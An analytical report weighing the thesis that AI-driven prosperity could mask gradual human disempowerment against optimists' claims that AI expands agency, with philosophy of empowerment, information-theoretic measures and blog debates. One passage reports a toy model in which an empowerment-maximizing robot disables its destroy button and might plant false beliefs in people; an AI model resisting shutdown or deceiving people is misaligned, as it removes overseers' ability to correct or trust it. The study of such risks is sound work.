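# Does AI-driven abundance expand human agency? The objections to masked disempowerment, tested on cases

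## The claim that comfort hides a loss of power, and the objection to it

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture little by little as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over work that people now do, without any AI system ever seizing power. Six researchers set it out in January 2025. They argue in part that living standards might keep rising during this loss, and that people who are doing well may not notice it or may see no reason to resist. This report calls that part of the argument "masked disempowerment". Its opponents, who include the heads of two large AI companies, hold that wealth, cheap expertise and better tools have usually given people more control over their lives, and that AI will continue the pattern.

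### How prosperity could mask the loss

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, boycotting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot run without human labour and thought. This dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, though it is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so its leaders have reason to keep the population educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. A firm needs workers and customers, and the customers have money mainly because they work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century.

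AI could remove the dependence. Earlier machines made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved on to work machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may leave little such work, since it could compete with people across nearly all cognitive jobs. Nobody has to plan the change, because a firm that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to a firm that does not, and governments face similar pressure from rival states and tight budgets. Companies that profit from replacing people can then spend the money on lobbying and shaping opinion, so people's loss of economic influence spreads to politics and culture.

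The loss comes in two degrees. Relative disempowerment leaves people rich, perhaps richer than today, but with a shrinking share of influence over the economy. They might live on dividends, government transfers or a universal basic income. GDP grows quickly, but AI systems increasingly decide what to produce, and more of the output serves ends that no person chose. The prosperity would be "potentially masking the underlying shift in economic power". In absolute disempowerment, which is harsher, people struggle to meet basic needs inside a wealthy economy, because AI-driven businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because markets stop supplying goods that only humans want.

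Kulveit and colleagues apply the relative version to culture and the state. For culture, they draw a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. For the state, they imagine low crime, little petty corruption, efficient services and continued elections. In this state, politicians ask AI systems what to legislate and how to draft it, and protest no longer works because the authorities can predict it and do not need the protesters' cooperation.

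The thesis is hard to check against present evidence. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise early in the transition to full automation, then collapse before it is complete. Rising wages in the early years would therefore fit both the thesis and the objection to it.

The paper's measure of success is also in tension with its view of disempowerment. It rates a social system as "aligned" according to how far the system satisfies what humans want, and a rich, entertained, well-administered population might have most of what it wants. By that measure alone, relative disempowerment could count as a good outcome. Kulveit and colleagues still consider it an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward ends of its own choosing. Their claim therefore rests partly on a judgement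 that control matters apart from comfort, and partly on a prediction that the comfort itself will become insecure, because a government that no longer needs its citizens has less to lose by rolling back their liberties.

The worry is much older than AI. Alexis de Tocqueville, in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), imagined a mild despotism that would look after citizens' pleasures and keep them in permanent childhood. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), drugs, entertainment and conditioning make people content with their subjection. Kulveit and colleagues add a mechanism in which competition alone is enough, without a guardian or a conspiracy.

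### Power and contentment

In this debate, agency is the ability to form one's own aims and act to achieve them. Empowerment is a gain in what a person or group can bring about, whether or not they feel better for it. Satisfaction is how content people say they are. If the company in a mining town doubled wages, built a swimming pool and bought up every other employer within commuting distance, a survey would probably find the miners more satisfied. But they would also have less power in one important respect, because a miner who fell out with the foreman would have nowhere else nearby to work.

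That miner has lost exit, the ability to leave an employer, partner, provider or state that treats you badly. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman paired exit with voice, which means trying to change an institution from within by complaining, suing, voting, striking or protesting. A complaint carries more weight when it comes from someone who could leave, but easy exit can also weaken voice, because the people best able to complain are often the first to go.

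The doubled wages might still let one family save enough to move to the coast, which would increase its individual agency, or control over its own life. Collective agency is a population's control over its shared institutions, which here includes the townspeople's say over the mine's waste and its closure. Collective agency could fall while families' savings grow, and faster if the families who leave are the ones who would have organized the campaign. Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about collective agency, while the AI companies write mostly about individual agency. Both could be right about the kind they discuss, which is one reason the two sides so often fail to address each other's claims.

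### From wealth to influence in four links

The objection to masked disempowerment works as a chain, and it needs every link:

1. Abundance gives people resources: money, time and tools.
2. Resources and cheap expertise widen what people can learn, whom they can leave and how they can organize.
3. People use those options.
4. The use gives them influence over their own lives and over the institutions they share.

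Ordinary examples support the objection. A worker with six months' savings can quit a job under a bully. A tenant who can have her lease explained for free learns that the landlord owes her repairs and how she and her neighbours might bring a claim together. If they bring it, the landlord changes his ways. He may do so even if they don't, since a landlord who knows his tenants could sue has a reason to fix the boiler. The objection requires only that enough people could act and that some do.

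Kulveit and colleagues assume that abundance brings resources in the relative case; people end up poor only in the absolute case. They also accept much of the second link, and expect AI to supply tutoring, mentoring and emotional support on a scale that human providers could never reach. They disagree with the optimists about organizing. A strike works because the employer loses output when the workers stay home. If AI systems can do the job, the strikers lose that leverage, and savings do not restore it, though they might let the strikers hold out longer.

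Tocqueville and Huxley would dispute the third link, because the comfortable citizens they describe have options but don't bother to use them. Kulveit and colleagues also touch on this, suggesting that AI-made entertainment and companionship could become far more gripping than today's social media and turn people into passive consumers of culture.

The deepest disagreement is about the last link, and it concerns shared institutions more than private lives. A person with a generous income and a brilliant adviser may run her own affairs well, but on this account her vote or petition moves a government partly because the government needs something from people like her. Taxing AI profits and sharing out the proceeds is the obvious remedy for lost wages, but according to Kulveit and colleagues it would weaken that influence further. Citizens would depend on the state for their income while the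 state no longer depended on them for revenue, much as in countries whose governments are funded by oil.

Optimists can answer in two ways. The first is to argue that people can keep their influence when the economy no longer needs their work. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work but still have considerable influence in elections. Critics can reply that pensioners live in societies that still depend on their children's labour. The second is to deny that the need for people will disappear at all, and public statements of the optimistic view rely heavily on this argument.

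### Who makes the optimistic case

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has repeatedly argued that AI can expand human agency. In *Three Observations* (2025), he called artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, "the biggest lever ever on human willfulness". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that AI "will give people more capability and agency", but adds that this "is not guaranteed", because a few companies could hold the power instead. He can also imagine periods when OpenAI would have to trade some empowerment for resilience.

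In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) use the arrival of electricity in rural American towns in the 1920s as their precedent. Pumps and refrigerators cut the hardest household work, light lengthened the day, and over the century people lived longer and earned more. Altman and Pachocki, too, write that the good future "will not happen automatically". But their example is mainly about living standards. It gives some support to the first two links, since a family with a free evening and a radio has options it lacked before, but it doesn't address whether farm families gained any say over the power company or the government.

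OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) describes how access turns into agency. It focuses on the gap between what AI systems can do and the value most people get from them, and it proposes giving more people the tools, including through a free version of ChatGPT funded by advertising. But OpenAI also reports that a typical power user uses seven times as much computing power as the typical user, and it expects usefulness to scale directly with computing power. A tool that everyone has can therefore still widen the gap between people. OpenAI's *The participation economy* does at least propose measuring what people can accomplish and who benefits, which fits the word agency.

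Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, states the individual version most fully in *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025). He promises everyone an AI beyond human ability that will help them reach their own goals and give them "greater agency to improve the world in the directions they choose". He contrasts this with a future in which AI automates all valuable work and humanity lives "on a dole of its output". Like Kulveit and colleagues, he does not think comfortable dependence is good enough.

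A year later, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026) described a future with personal agents that work around the clock, a tutor with a doctorate in every subject, and tools that let very small teams run large businesses. Zuckerberg predicts more employment over time because computing power will stay finite, so it will make more sense to use it to invent valuable new things than to automate existing jobs. If he is right, the economy will keep depending on people, and the condition for gradual disempowerment will never arise. But that would not show that people would keep their influence if the economy stopped depending on them.

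The essay does include an argument about institutions, which most statements of this kind lack. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he would have an unfair advantage in court even when he was in the wrong. But Zuckerberg thinks that if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side can often afford a much better lawyer than the other. He extends this argument to business and politics, where empowered people would check one another as well as companies and governments.

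This openly states the fourth link, which depends on the parties having roughly equal amounts of AI. Zuckerberg's own proposals make that doubtful. He expects law enforcement and the military to have more computing power than private citizens, and so to get more intelligence out of the same models. This may be a safeguard against criminals, as he believes, but it fits poorly with a balance that favours individuals over the state. People who want more than Meta's free service would bid for computing power in an auction, where richer bidders can usually buy more.

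Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, replied that Meta's path is "one of human replacement and disempowerment" (Fortune, 2026). But he wants governments to favour tools that people can control, as well as to facilitate a pause on advanced AI development. Many people who worry about disempowerment agree that tools can empower those who hold them.

Two works from 2025 are fairly optimistic but attach more conditions. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Greg Beato argue in *Superagency* that when millions of people take up AI at once, each person gains from everyone else's use as well as their own. The United Nations Development Programme says in its *Human Development Report 2025* that whether AI widens people's possibilities depends on what societies decide to do with it.

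Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team and writes there in his own name, also raises this worry. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) argues that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and that autonomous weapons and revenue from data centres could remove that need. He writes that people could be on their way to disempowerment while they still vote for their representatives. In *The Silent Consensus*, a Harvard lecture from October 2026 published by OpenAI, he describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate and allocate capital better than any human team, which gives its owners every incentive to let the systems run it. Ball grants that people might benefit tremendously if this happened across the economy, but he argues that they would still have given up their primacy over commerce.

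The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* attacked the lecture, arguing that Ball's remedies would restrict knowledge of advanced AI to a trusted few. This reading is hostile, but the problem behind it is real, and Zuckerberg raises it too. Measures that protect a population's collective control may take capable tools away from individuals, and may strengthen whoever still has them.

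By the end of the year, OpenAI had moved some way toward Ball's position. In its *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman make human empowerment the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Here they concede something to Kulveit and colleagues, because limiting the gap in capability between people and machines would have no point if all that mattered were how much each person could do with the new tools.

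## How to tell empowerment from satisfaction

Asking people whether they are content cannot settle this dispute. Both sides expect them to be, so rising satisfaction is little evidence for one view over the other.

Power and contentment can also move in opposite directions. The development economist Sabina Alkire opens a paper on measuring agency with Frederick Douglass, who learned to read while enslaved in the United States. In his 1845 autobiography, Douglass wrote that the thought of freedom was then "ever present to torment me with a sense of my wretched condition". On a satisfaction scale, learning to read would have looked like a harm. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry district of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but felt no anger about it. After a government programme encouraged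 them to question their situation, they became less content and began to press officials for water and electricity.

People can also be satisfied when they are badly off. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains why the economist Amartya Sen distrusts self-reports with the example of very sick people, who may say, and believe, that their health is fine. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns puts his conclusion more bluntly, saying we should not accept a view of well-being on which a contented slave is leading a good life.

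Contentment is still some evidence of empowerment. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people performing a control task associated having little effect with frustration, and did better when they had more. This slightly supports the optimists, since it suggests that people may notice and dislike losing control. But citizens might need decades to find out that a parliament has stopped responding to them, whereas a player notices within seconds that a joystick has stopped working.

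### Five questions to put to a case

Sen keeps well-being apart from agency, which covers whatever goals a person has reason to value, including goals that make her own life harder. A hunger striker exercises agency at the expense of her well-being. If agency is what matters in this dispute, the evidence has to be about what people can do and what others can do to them. Five questions bring that out:

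1. Options: can people do more of what they have reason to value?
2. Withdrawal: what is left if the provider takes the tool or the money away?
3. Contest: can they refuse, leave or overturn a decision?
4. Information: would they still approve if they knew the alternatives and the results?
5. Share: does their influence over common decisions rise or fall?

The question about options comes from Sen's work. He calls the things a person can really do or be her "capabilities", and distinguishes them from her resources and her formal rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the right to vote but no transport to her polling station 200 kilometres away. Two people with equal resources can also have different capabilities, as when one has to spend much of her money on a wheelchair to get about. So a free AI lawyer enlarges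 a tenant's options only if she can also afford the court fee and take the day off work.

*Resources, Agency, Achievements* (Kabeer, 1999) defines empowerment as the process by which people who were denied the ability to make strategic life choices acquire it. Strategic choices, such as how to earn a living and whether to marry, matter much more than others. By this standard, a wider choice of yoghurt flavours does very little to empower anyone. Kabeer divides the ability to choose into resources, agency and achievements, which are roughly what people have to work with, how they decide and act, and what comes of it. In a lecture reported by BroadAgenda, she warned against assuming that resources meant for women reach them, or that resources which do arrive increase what the women can do.

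Surveys often measure empowerment by asking who makes the decisions. *Concepts and Measures of Agency Empowerment and Related Issues* (2022) describes a widely used set of questions about who in a household decides on healthcare, large purchases and visits to relatives. The possible answers include the respondent, her partner and the two jointly. These questions are a better measure of power than a happiness score, but a wife may decide on the shopping only because her husband finds it dull, and he may be able to take the decision back whenever he likes. The method would be even less reliable with AI, because someone who approves every plan her AI assistant proposes without reading it can truthfully answer that she makes the decisions.

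That husband can take the decision back, which is why it matters whether a benefit can be withdrawn. Kabeer's definition of resources includes future claims as well as present access. A pensioner with a legal right to her pension is therefore better placed than a nephew living on a rich uncle's allowance, even if they receive the same amount. An AI provider can withdraw a service without ill will, by raising the price, retiring a model or going bankrupt. Most people already depend on things they could not replace, such as the electricity grid, so dependence alone is weak evidence of disempowerment. It matters more how much worse off a person would be without the service, and whether anyone can take it away at will.

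People ordinarily contest a decision through what Hirschman called exit and voice, but he also showed how exit can fail. If disgruntled customers of two equally bad firms change places, neither firm has much reason to improve. His book began with Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad partly because their most demanding customers had moved to lorries and the public treasury covered the losses. Being able to switch between AI providers may do little for users if they all offer much the same terms.

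Good treatment doesn't show whether people can contest decisions either. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. The slave is still unfree, because the master could change his mind and nobody could stop him. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, the absence of such unchecked power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars think the freedom in Sen's approach is closer to this than to other ideas of freedom. The two can still differ, since a generous master can give a slave many options while keeping his power over him. A company that treats its users well but can close any account without appeal is like the master in this one respect.

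The question about information comes from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), which examines adaptive preferences, the ones a person has unconsciously fitted to what she can get. Elster thinks experience of the alternatives helps to tell these apart from considered preferences. If someone has lived in both the city and the country and prefers the country wherever she is, her preference probably isn't adaptive. Kabeer's *Gender equality and women's empowerment* (2005) adds that alternatives must exist and that people must be able to see them, because some apparent choices rest on an earlier denial of choice.

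For a single tool, researchers can come close to testing this. They could show a borrower the three mortgages her assistant passed over, with the total cost of each, and ask whether she still likes its choice. They can't do the same for a whole society, because nobody can live in a version of their country that chose differently. Even for the mortgage, how researchers present the alternatives may change what she wants.

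Influence over common decisions needs its own question because none of these four captures the relative loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Suppose the residents of a mining town and the mine's owners can each hire one campaigner in a dispute over waste. Ten years later, the residents can hire two and the owners ten. The residents' means have doubled, but their share of the campaigners has fallen from a half to a sixth.

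A group's share can also fall for good reasons. When women won the vote, men's share of the electorate dropped by about half, but this was not the kind of disempowerment at issue here. The worry is that influence will pass from the population to a company, a government or an AI system that the population cannot steer.

### The charge of paternalism

A satisfied user might reasonably resent these questions. She says her assistant has improved her life, and a stranger replies that she has lost power, or that she would think differently if she knew more. The question about options lets the stranger judge what she has reason to value, and the question about information replaces her actual answer with a hypothetical one. Educated people have often used the idea of "false consciousness" to dismiss what poorer people told them they wanted. A regulator could similarly ban a popular AI tool on the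 ground that its users only think they like it.

Nussbaum's partial reply is that governments should secure capabilities and then leave people free not to use them, so someone with plenty of food can still fast. She also points out that every legal system overrides some preferences, including a husband's wish to control his wife, so refusing to judge any preference isn't neutral between the two spouses.

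Serene Khader is more cautious in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She thinks outsiders are too quick to decide that poor women have internalized their oppression. A woman who eats last may know that she deserves better, and accept the arrangement because she needs her in-laws' support. Khader treats a preference as suspect only if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions, and would probably change under better ones. Even then, the suspicion is a reason to talk with the person and improve her conditions, and does not justify coercing her.

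Another reply is to let people define the measures themselves. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, describes a social movement in Bangladesh whose members explained in their own words what they had gained from it. The movement used their accounts to track change over time, and analysts outside the villages then turned the results into statistics. Letting members define the measures removes much of the condescension, though they can only report the gains and losses they have noticed.

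The objection is weaker against the questions about withdrawal, contest and share, because they don't require second-guessing what a person wants. Whether a shopkeeper could trade next month without her AI provider is a matter of fact, however she feels about it. If she couldn't, but is happy with the bargain, she has less power than she could have, though it doesn't follow that anyone should interfere. Consent is a weaker defence when the loss is collective, because people who happily give up their part in public decisions also make it easier for the authorities to ignore neighbours who wanted to keep theirs.

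### Counting the outcomes within reach

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a numerical measure of power called empowerment. It measures how far an agent can affect what it later perceives. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because owning one leaves them better prepared. The measure is meant to apply to any agent, whatever its goals. Klyubin's team said it could cover money in a bank account, rank among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium.

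The idea comes from the theory of communication. Treat the world as a telephone line, with a person's action A as the message sent and the later state S as the message received. If every action produces a different state, someone who sees only the state can work out which action she took. If the state is the same whatever she does, it carries no trace of her. Mutual information, written I(A; S), is the average amount that the state reveals about the action, in bits. It depends on how often she uses each action, so the measure takes the highest value that any mix of actions could produce. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity:

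empowerment = max I(A; S) = max [H(S) − H(S|A)]

H(S) is the uncertainty about the state before the action is known, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. In a deterministic world, each action leads to exactly one state, so H(S|A) is zero. H(S) is greatest when every reachable state is equally likely, and it then equals log₂ of the number of reachable states. Empowerment is therefore log₂ of the number of states the person can reach, whether or not they ever bring any of them about.

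For example, suppose a walker on an open grid can move to one of the four neighbouring squares or stay put at each step. Two steps allow 5 × 5 = 25 sequences of actions, but from the middle of the grid these end on only 13 different squares, which gives 3.70 bits. From a corner, where walls block many moves, the same 25 sequences reach only 6 squares, or 2.58 bits.

Suppose two bakers each use an AI service to run a shop. Baker A has handed over her accounts, orders and supplier contacts to the service, and can choose among 12 outcomes for the business at the end of the month. If the provider withdraws the service, she can only close. Baker B uses a weaker service and keeps her own books. She can choose among 8 outcomes, and would still have 6 without the service.

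| | Outcomes with the service | Bits | Outcomes after withdrawal | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3.58 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 3.00 | 6 | 2.58 |

A has more bits than B while the service runs, but fewer once it stops. If both face the same chance of losing their provider, B has more bits on average when that chance is above about 18%. Averaging the number of outcomes instead of its logarithm would raise the break-even point to 44%, because the logarithm gives very heavy weight to the loss of a person's last few options. That weighting may be the right way to think about power, but it is a judgement that the arithmetic alone doesn't justify.

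More seriously, the measure counts outcomes nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a machine with two settings. On the first, a person has seven working switches but can reach none of her four possible goals. At each of three steps she can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, or 9 bits. (The paper counts whole histories, whereas Klyubin's team counted end states.) On the second, the switches are dead, but she can reach any one of the four goals at the first, second or third step, or not at all. That makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An AI system that maximized the measure would choose the first setting, where she can reach none of her goals.

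The result also depends on how finely the observer divides up the outcomes. If a shop with 40 unsold loaves counts as a different outcome from a shop with 41, the baker's score goes up even though she has no more power. The measure also ignores human error, so a menu of a thousand options scores higher than a menu of ten even if most people would struggle to choose from it.

### A measure built on goals

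Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to fix these faults by counting the goals a person could attain. For each goal in a large set, they estimate the probability C that she would reach it if she tried, with a discount for delay. The estimate uses a model of human behavior that includes mistakes. Her power is log₂ of the sum of C^ζ over all the goals. They argue for setting ζ to 2, which favors goals she can reach reliably. If she can attain k goals for certain and no others, the formula gives log₂ k, as before.

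Unreliable help then loses much of its value. Suppose each of baker A's 12 outcomes is a goal, but her assistant misunderstands her half the time. Leaving delays aside, her score is log₂(12 × 0.5²), or about 1.58 bits. If B's 8 outcomes are certain, B scores 3 bits and is ahead even before anyone withdraws anything.

Heitzig and Potham work out how an AI system pursuing such a measure would behave in simple models. It would keep menus short. If a person is nine times as likely to pick the item she wants as any given other item, their formula puts the best menu at eight items. If people give wrong orders 10% of the time and waiting does them little harm, the system would ask for confirmation once before acting. It would also make binding promises, since people can plan better when they know what it will do.

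The proposal also combines different people's scores. This matters because an assistant that widens one person's options may narrow those of the people around her. The formula gives extra weight to those with the least power. Under one parameter setting, one person's drop from one bit to zero outweighs any gain, however large, to three others who also started with one bit.

To account for withdrawal, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume, when it plans, that at every step it has a small chance of failing permanently or even turning against people. Such a system would have a reason to leave baker A with her own records and skills, because they would keep her options open after it was gone.

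It would do worse on contest. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, a robot has a pause button and a destroy button. Under most settings of the model, the robot disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless the person would press it too often or lose too much while the robot was off. By their measure, this preserves human power, even though the person can no longer get rid of the robot. Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that such a system might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped those people attain their goals.

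Influence over common decisions is even harder to measure one person at a time. A single vote almost never decides an election, so one voter's chance of changing the government is close to zero in both a working democracy and a sham one, and a sum of individual scores would barely differ between them. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could measure the power of groups to achieve shared goals, but they don't develop the idea, and they leave people's ability to affect one another's power to later research. So far the whole proposal rests on proofs and toy models, and they call for independent critics to look for ways it could fail.

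### Watching for disempowerment in use

A measure can be useful for monitoring an AI system even if it would be dangerous as the system's goal. Counting how much people use AI won't do, since heavy use fits a programmer who builds things she never could before as well as one who no longer understands her own code. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a calculation from the logs of a working system. It needs two figures: p, how often users get what they were trying to get, and q, how often they would get it by chance. From these they derive

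p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is a guaranteed minimum for how much the outcomes reveal about what users wanted.

With four possible goals and outcomes that each satisfy exactly one, chance success is 25% and outcomes can reveal at most 2 bits. The formula gives 1.37 bits if users succeed 90% of the time and 0.21 if they succeed 50% of the time. But if the system thwarts users every time, the figure rises to 0.42, because consistent failure also reveals something about what they wanted. Anyone using the figure must therefore check that p is above q. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the same point with an interface that swaps two goals. The outcomes are just as informative as before, but the user never gets what she asked for.

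The choice of measure matters even without such tricks. Across 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 situations each, the same situation scored highest on both channel capacity and the informativeness of outcomes only 57.8% of the time.

This kind of monitoring would catch a service that was getting worse at doing what users ask. But it depends on correctly labelling each user's aims, and because it takes those aims as given, it would miss adaptive preferences. It would also miss what researchers call situational disempowerment, in which conversations with an assistant distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Logs cover only periods when the service is running, so they cannot show what users could do without it. Researchers would learn more about that by switching the service off for a month for a random sample of willing users than from years of logs.

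## The replies to the gradual disempowerment paper

Nobody can run a controlled experiment on how AI affects a whole economy, so critics of gradual disempowerment have mostly disputed its mechanism. They made their arguments on blogs and forums, where several of the paper's co-authors replied. The two best-known objections come from Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, and Tom Davidson, who researches how AI could concentrate power. Cowen doubts that people will lose power at all, while Davidson thinks most people might lose it to a few others.

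### Competition without collusion

Cowen called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but said he was "very far from convinced". In *Gradual Empowerment?*, on his blog Marginal Revolution, he asks when humans were ever in control. He argues that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a society that acts together against him, and never will, with or without AI. Yet societies hardly ever do this to anyone except extreme criminals, because the powerful don't collude enough to exploit the vulnerable. The rich rarely act as a bloc, especially across borders, and Cowen sees no reason why American and Chinese AI systems would. He also points out that people were already cloning DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, for very little money, so he expects many humans to own AI and to check one another. He thinks the most likely outcome is "checks and balances forever".

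The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, replied that competition is enough to push people out of decisions, so the paper's argument doesn't rely on collusion. He argues that people would lose control even in the decentralized future Cowen hopes for, where everyone has a superintelligent assistant that obeys only its user, because anyone who kept making their own decisions would fall behind. To prevent this, humans would have to collude, which they find hard.

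Cowen's example fits this reply fairly well. Employers don't conspire against a single worker, and if they tried, one of them could gain by hiring her. But this competition between employers protects her only while she is worth hiring. When tractors became cheap, farmers replaced their horses without any conspiracy. Each farmer bought a tractor for his own reasons, and competition between farmers sped up the change.

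Unlike horses, people have property and legal rights, and plenty of people who produce nothing live safely. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum saw this as a reason for optimism about AI. The commenter argued that each of us is hopelessly weak compared with everyone else combined, but we don't live in fear, because the law protects us, and it could protect humanity from AI systems in the same way. Another commenter asked whether chimpanzees could have established a law that kept humans out of their habitat.

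The chimpanzee question is fair. Today, pensioners and people who can't work have the protection of a society that still needs other people's labour. Cowen gives good grounds for thinking that a weak individual is safe in an economy that needs people, but much less reason to think people would be safe in one that doesn't.

His doubt about whether humans were ever in control is harder to dismiss. The word "disempowerment" implies that people are losing something they have, and it isn't obvious what that is. Another forum critic noted that a majority of citizens in a democracy can't reliably make one company turn off one data centre, because of legal protections. Someone replied that a large enough majority could usually get a law passed if it cared a lot, though less reliably if it didn't include powerful people.

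Mowshowitz describes people's power as closer to a brake. Institutions constantly fail people, and when they fail badly enough, people stop cooperating and the institutions have to change. People can have this power without agreeing on a direction, so Cowen may be right that nobody was steering. But this kind of power also depends the most on institutions needing people.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2026 reply, starts from a similar doubt about whether institutions serve people as well today as Kulveit and colleagues assume, but its conclusion is gloomier. It argues that disempowerment began before anyone started to measure it, and that if public understanding has already declined, a society may be unable to recognize that its institutions are drifting, let alone coordinate a response.

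The paper's supporters also disagree about how new the problem is. One sees AI as continuing an older trend, in which technologies that process information and model people's behaviour help turn money into influence. He said David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, would instead stress that things change once humans become redundant. If AI continues the trend, two centuries of automation are relevant evidence, and much of it favours the optimists, since people grew far richer without becoming powerless. If AI breaks with the past, those gains predict little, because they came while machines still needed workers. Most historical counterexamples then don't count against the thesis, but there is also little historical evidence for it.

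### Owners without wages

Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), accepts that people will stop earning wages but argues that they need not lose economic power, because they will still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, anyone with computing power can make more of them, so competition could push their pay down to the cost of running them and leave them nothing to save. If they earn more than that, governments can tax the income at over 50% and pass it on to people. Owners wouldn't need to be skilled investors, because capable AI could invest for them.

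Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, answered in the comments under Davidson's post that property and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them, so more would depend on the state than does now. Davidson asked why, since property already depends entirely on the state. Another participant replied on Kulveit's behalf that wages limit the damage, because a worker who loses her savings can keep earning, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

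Kulveit also argued that income can be in someone's name without being under their control. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors go back to about the thirteenth century, when the king had considerable control over customs duties and could spend the money. The present king has almost no such control. In the same way, people might own the AI economy on paper but have little say in what it does.

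One commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly and gradually. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave up power because they had seen what could happen if they didn't. This is a good objection to the idea that people wouldn't notice they were losing power. It doesn't refute Kulveit's point about ownership, because the revenue was still nominally the king's after he had lost control of it.

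The blogger Beren argued against relying on ownership in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), before the paper came out, and Kulveit cites the essay. Landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but within 100 to 200 years they were at best minor players. Beren thinks they struggled to buy into the new economy because much of the growth came from new firms and industries. Many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy a stake. Index funds have the same weakness today, since they hold big established companies and miss most start-ups.

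Access to the best investments is also unequal. In a comment under Davidson's post, a defender of the paper noted that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another commenter replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. The rules would then help well-connected humans get ahead of other humans, but it is unclear why AI systems would gain.

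The best answer to Beren, made in the comments on his essay, is that aristocrats had to rely on founders and managers who had interests of their own and knew more than the aristocrats did. A nobleman with a tenth of the capital would probably have kept that share if a tenth of all industrialists and workers had been devoted to making him richer. AI systems that were truly loyal would give their owners that advantage.

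But loyal AI would have to perform as well as other AI, or nearly as well. One of the paper's co-authors thinks developers will face extreme trade-offs between safety and performance, so competition would stop them from using a method of making AI loyal even if they had one.

### How fast a share can shrink

The dispute about ownership turns largely on rates of growth. Suppose people direct all spending at the start, the spending they direct grows 3% a year, and the economy grows 20% a year. After t years, their share is

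(1.03 / 1.20)^t.

People get a little richer every year, and after 20 years they have 1.8 times as much to spend. The economy is by then 38 times as large, and they direct 4.7% of it. Their share halves about every four and a half years.

Now suppose people own all the capital and nothing else can own any. Every dollar of profit then belongs to a person, so people's share stays at 100% however fast the economy grows. If they reinvest less, the whole economy grows more slowly, but their share doesn't fall. It can fall only if something else accumulates wealth, such as an AI system with property rights, a company its shareholders no longer control, or a state agency that answers to nobody.

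Once such a rival exists, even a modest gap in growth compounds. The table shows the effect of different growth rates in people's spending when the economy grows at 20%.

| Yearly growth in people's spending | Spending after 20 years (start = 1) | Share people direct after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38.3 | 100% |
| 18% | 27.4 | 71% |
| 15% | 16.4 | 43% |
| 10% | 6.7 | 18% |
| 3% | 1.8 | 4.7% |

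At 15%, people would be 16 times richer and would direct less than half of the economy. Few would have much reason to protest, which is how masked disempowerment would appear to the people experiencing it.

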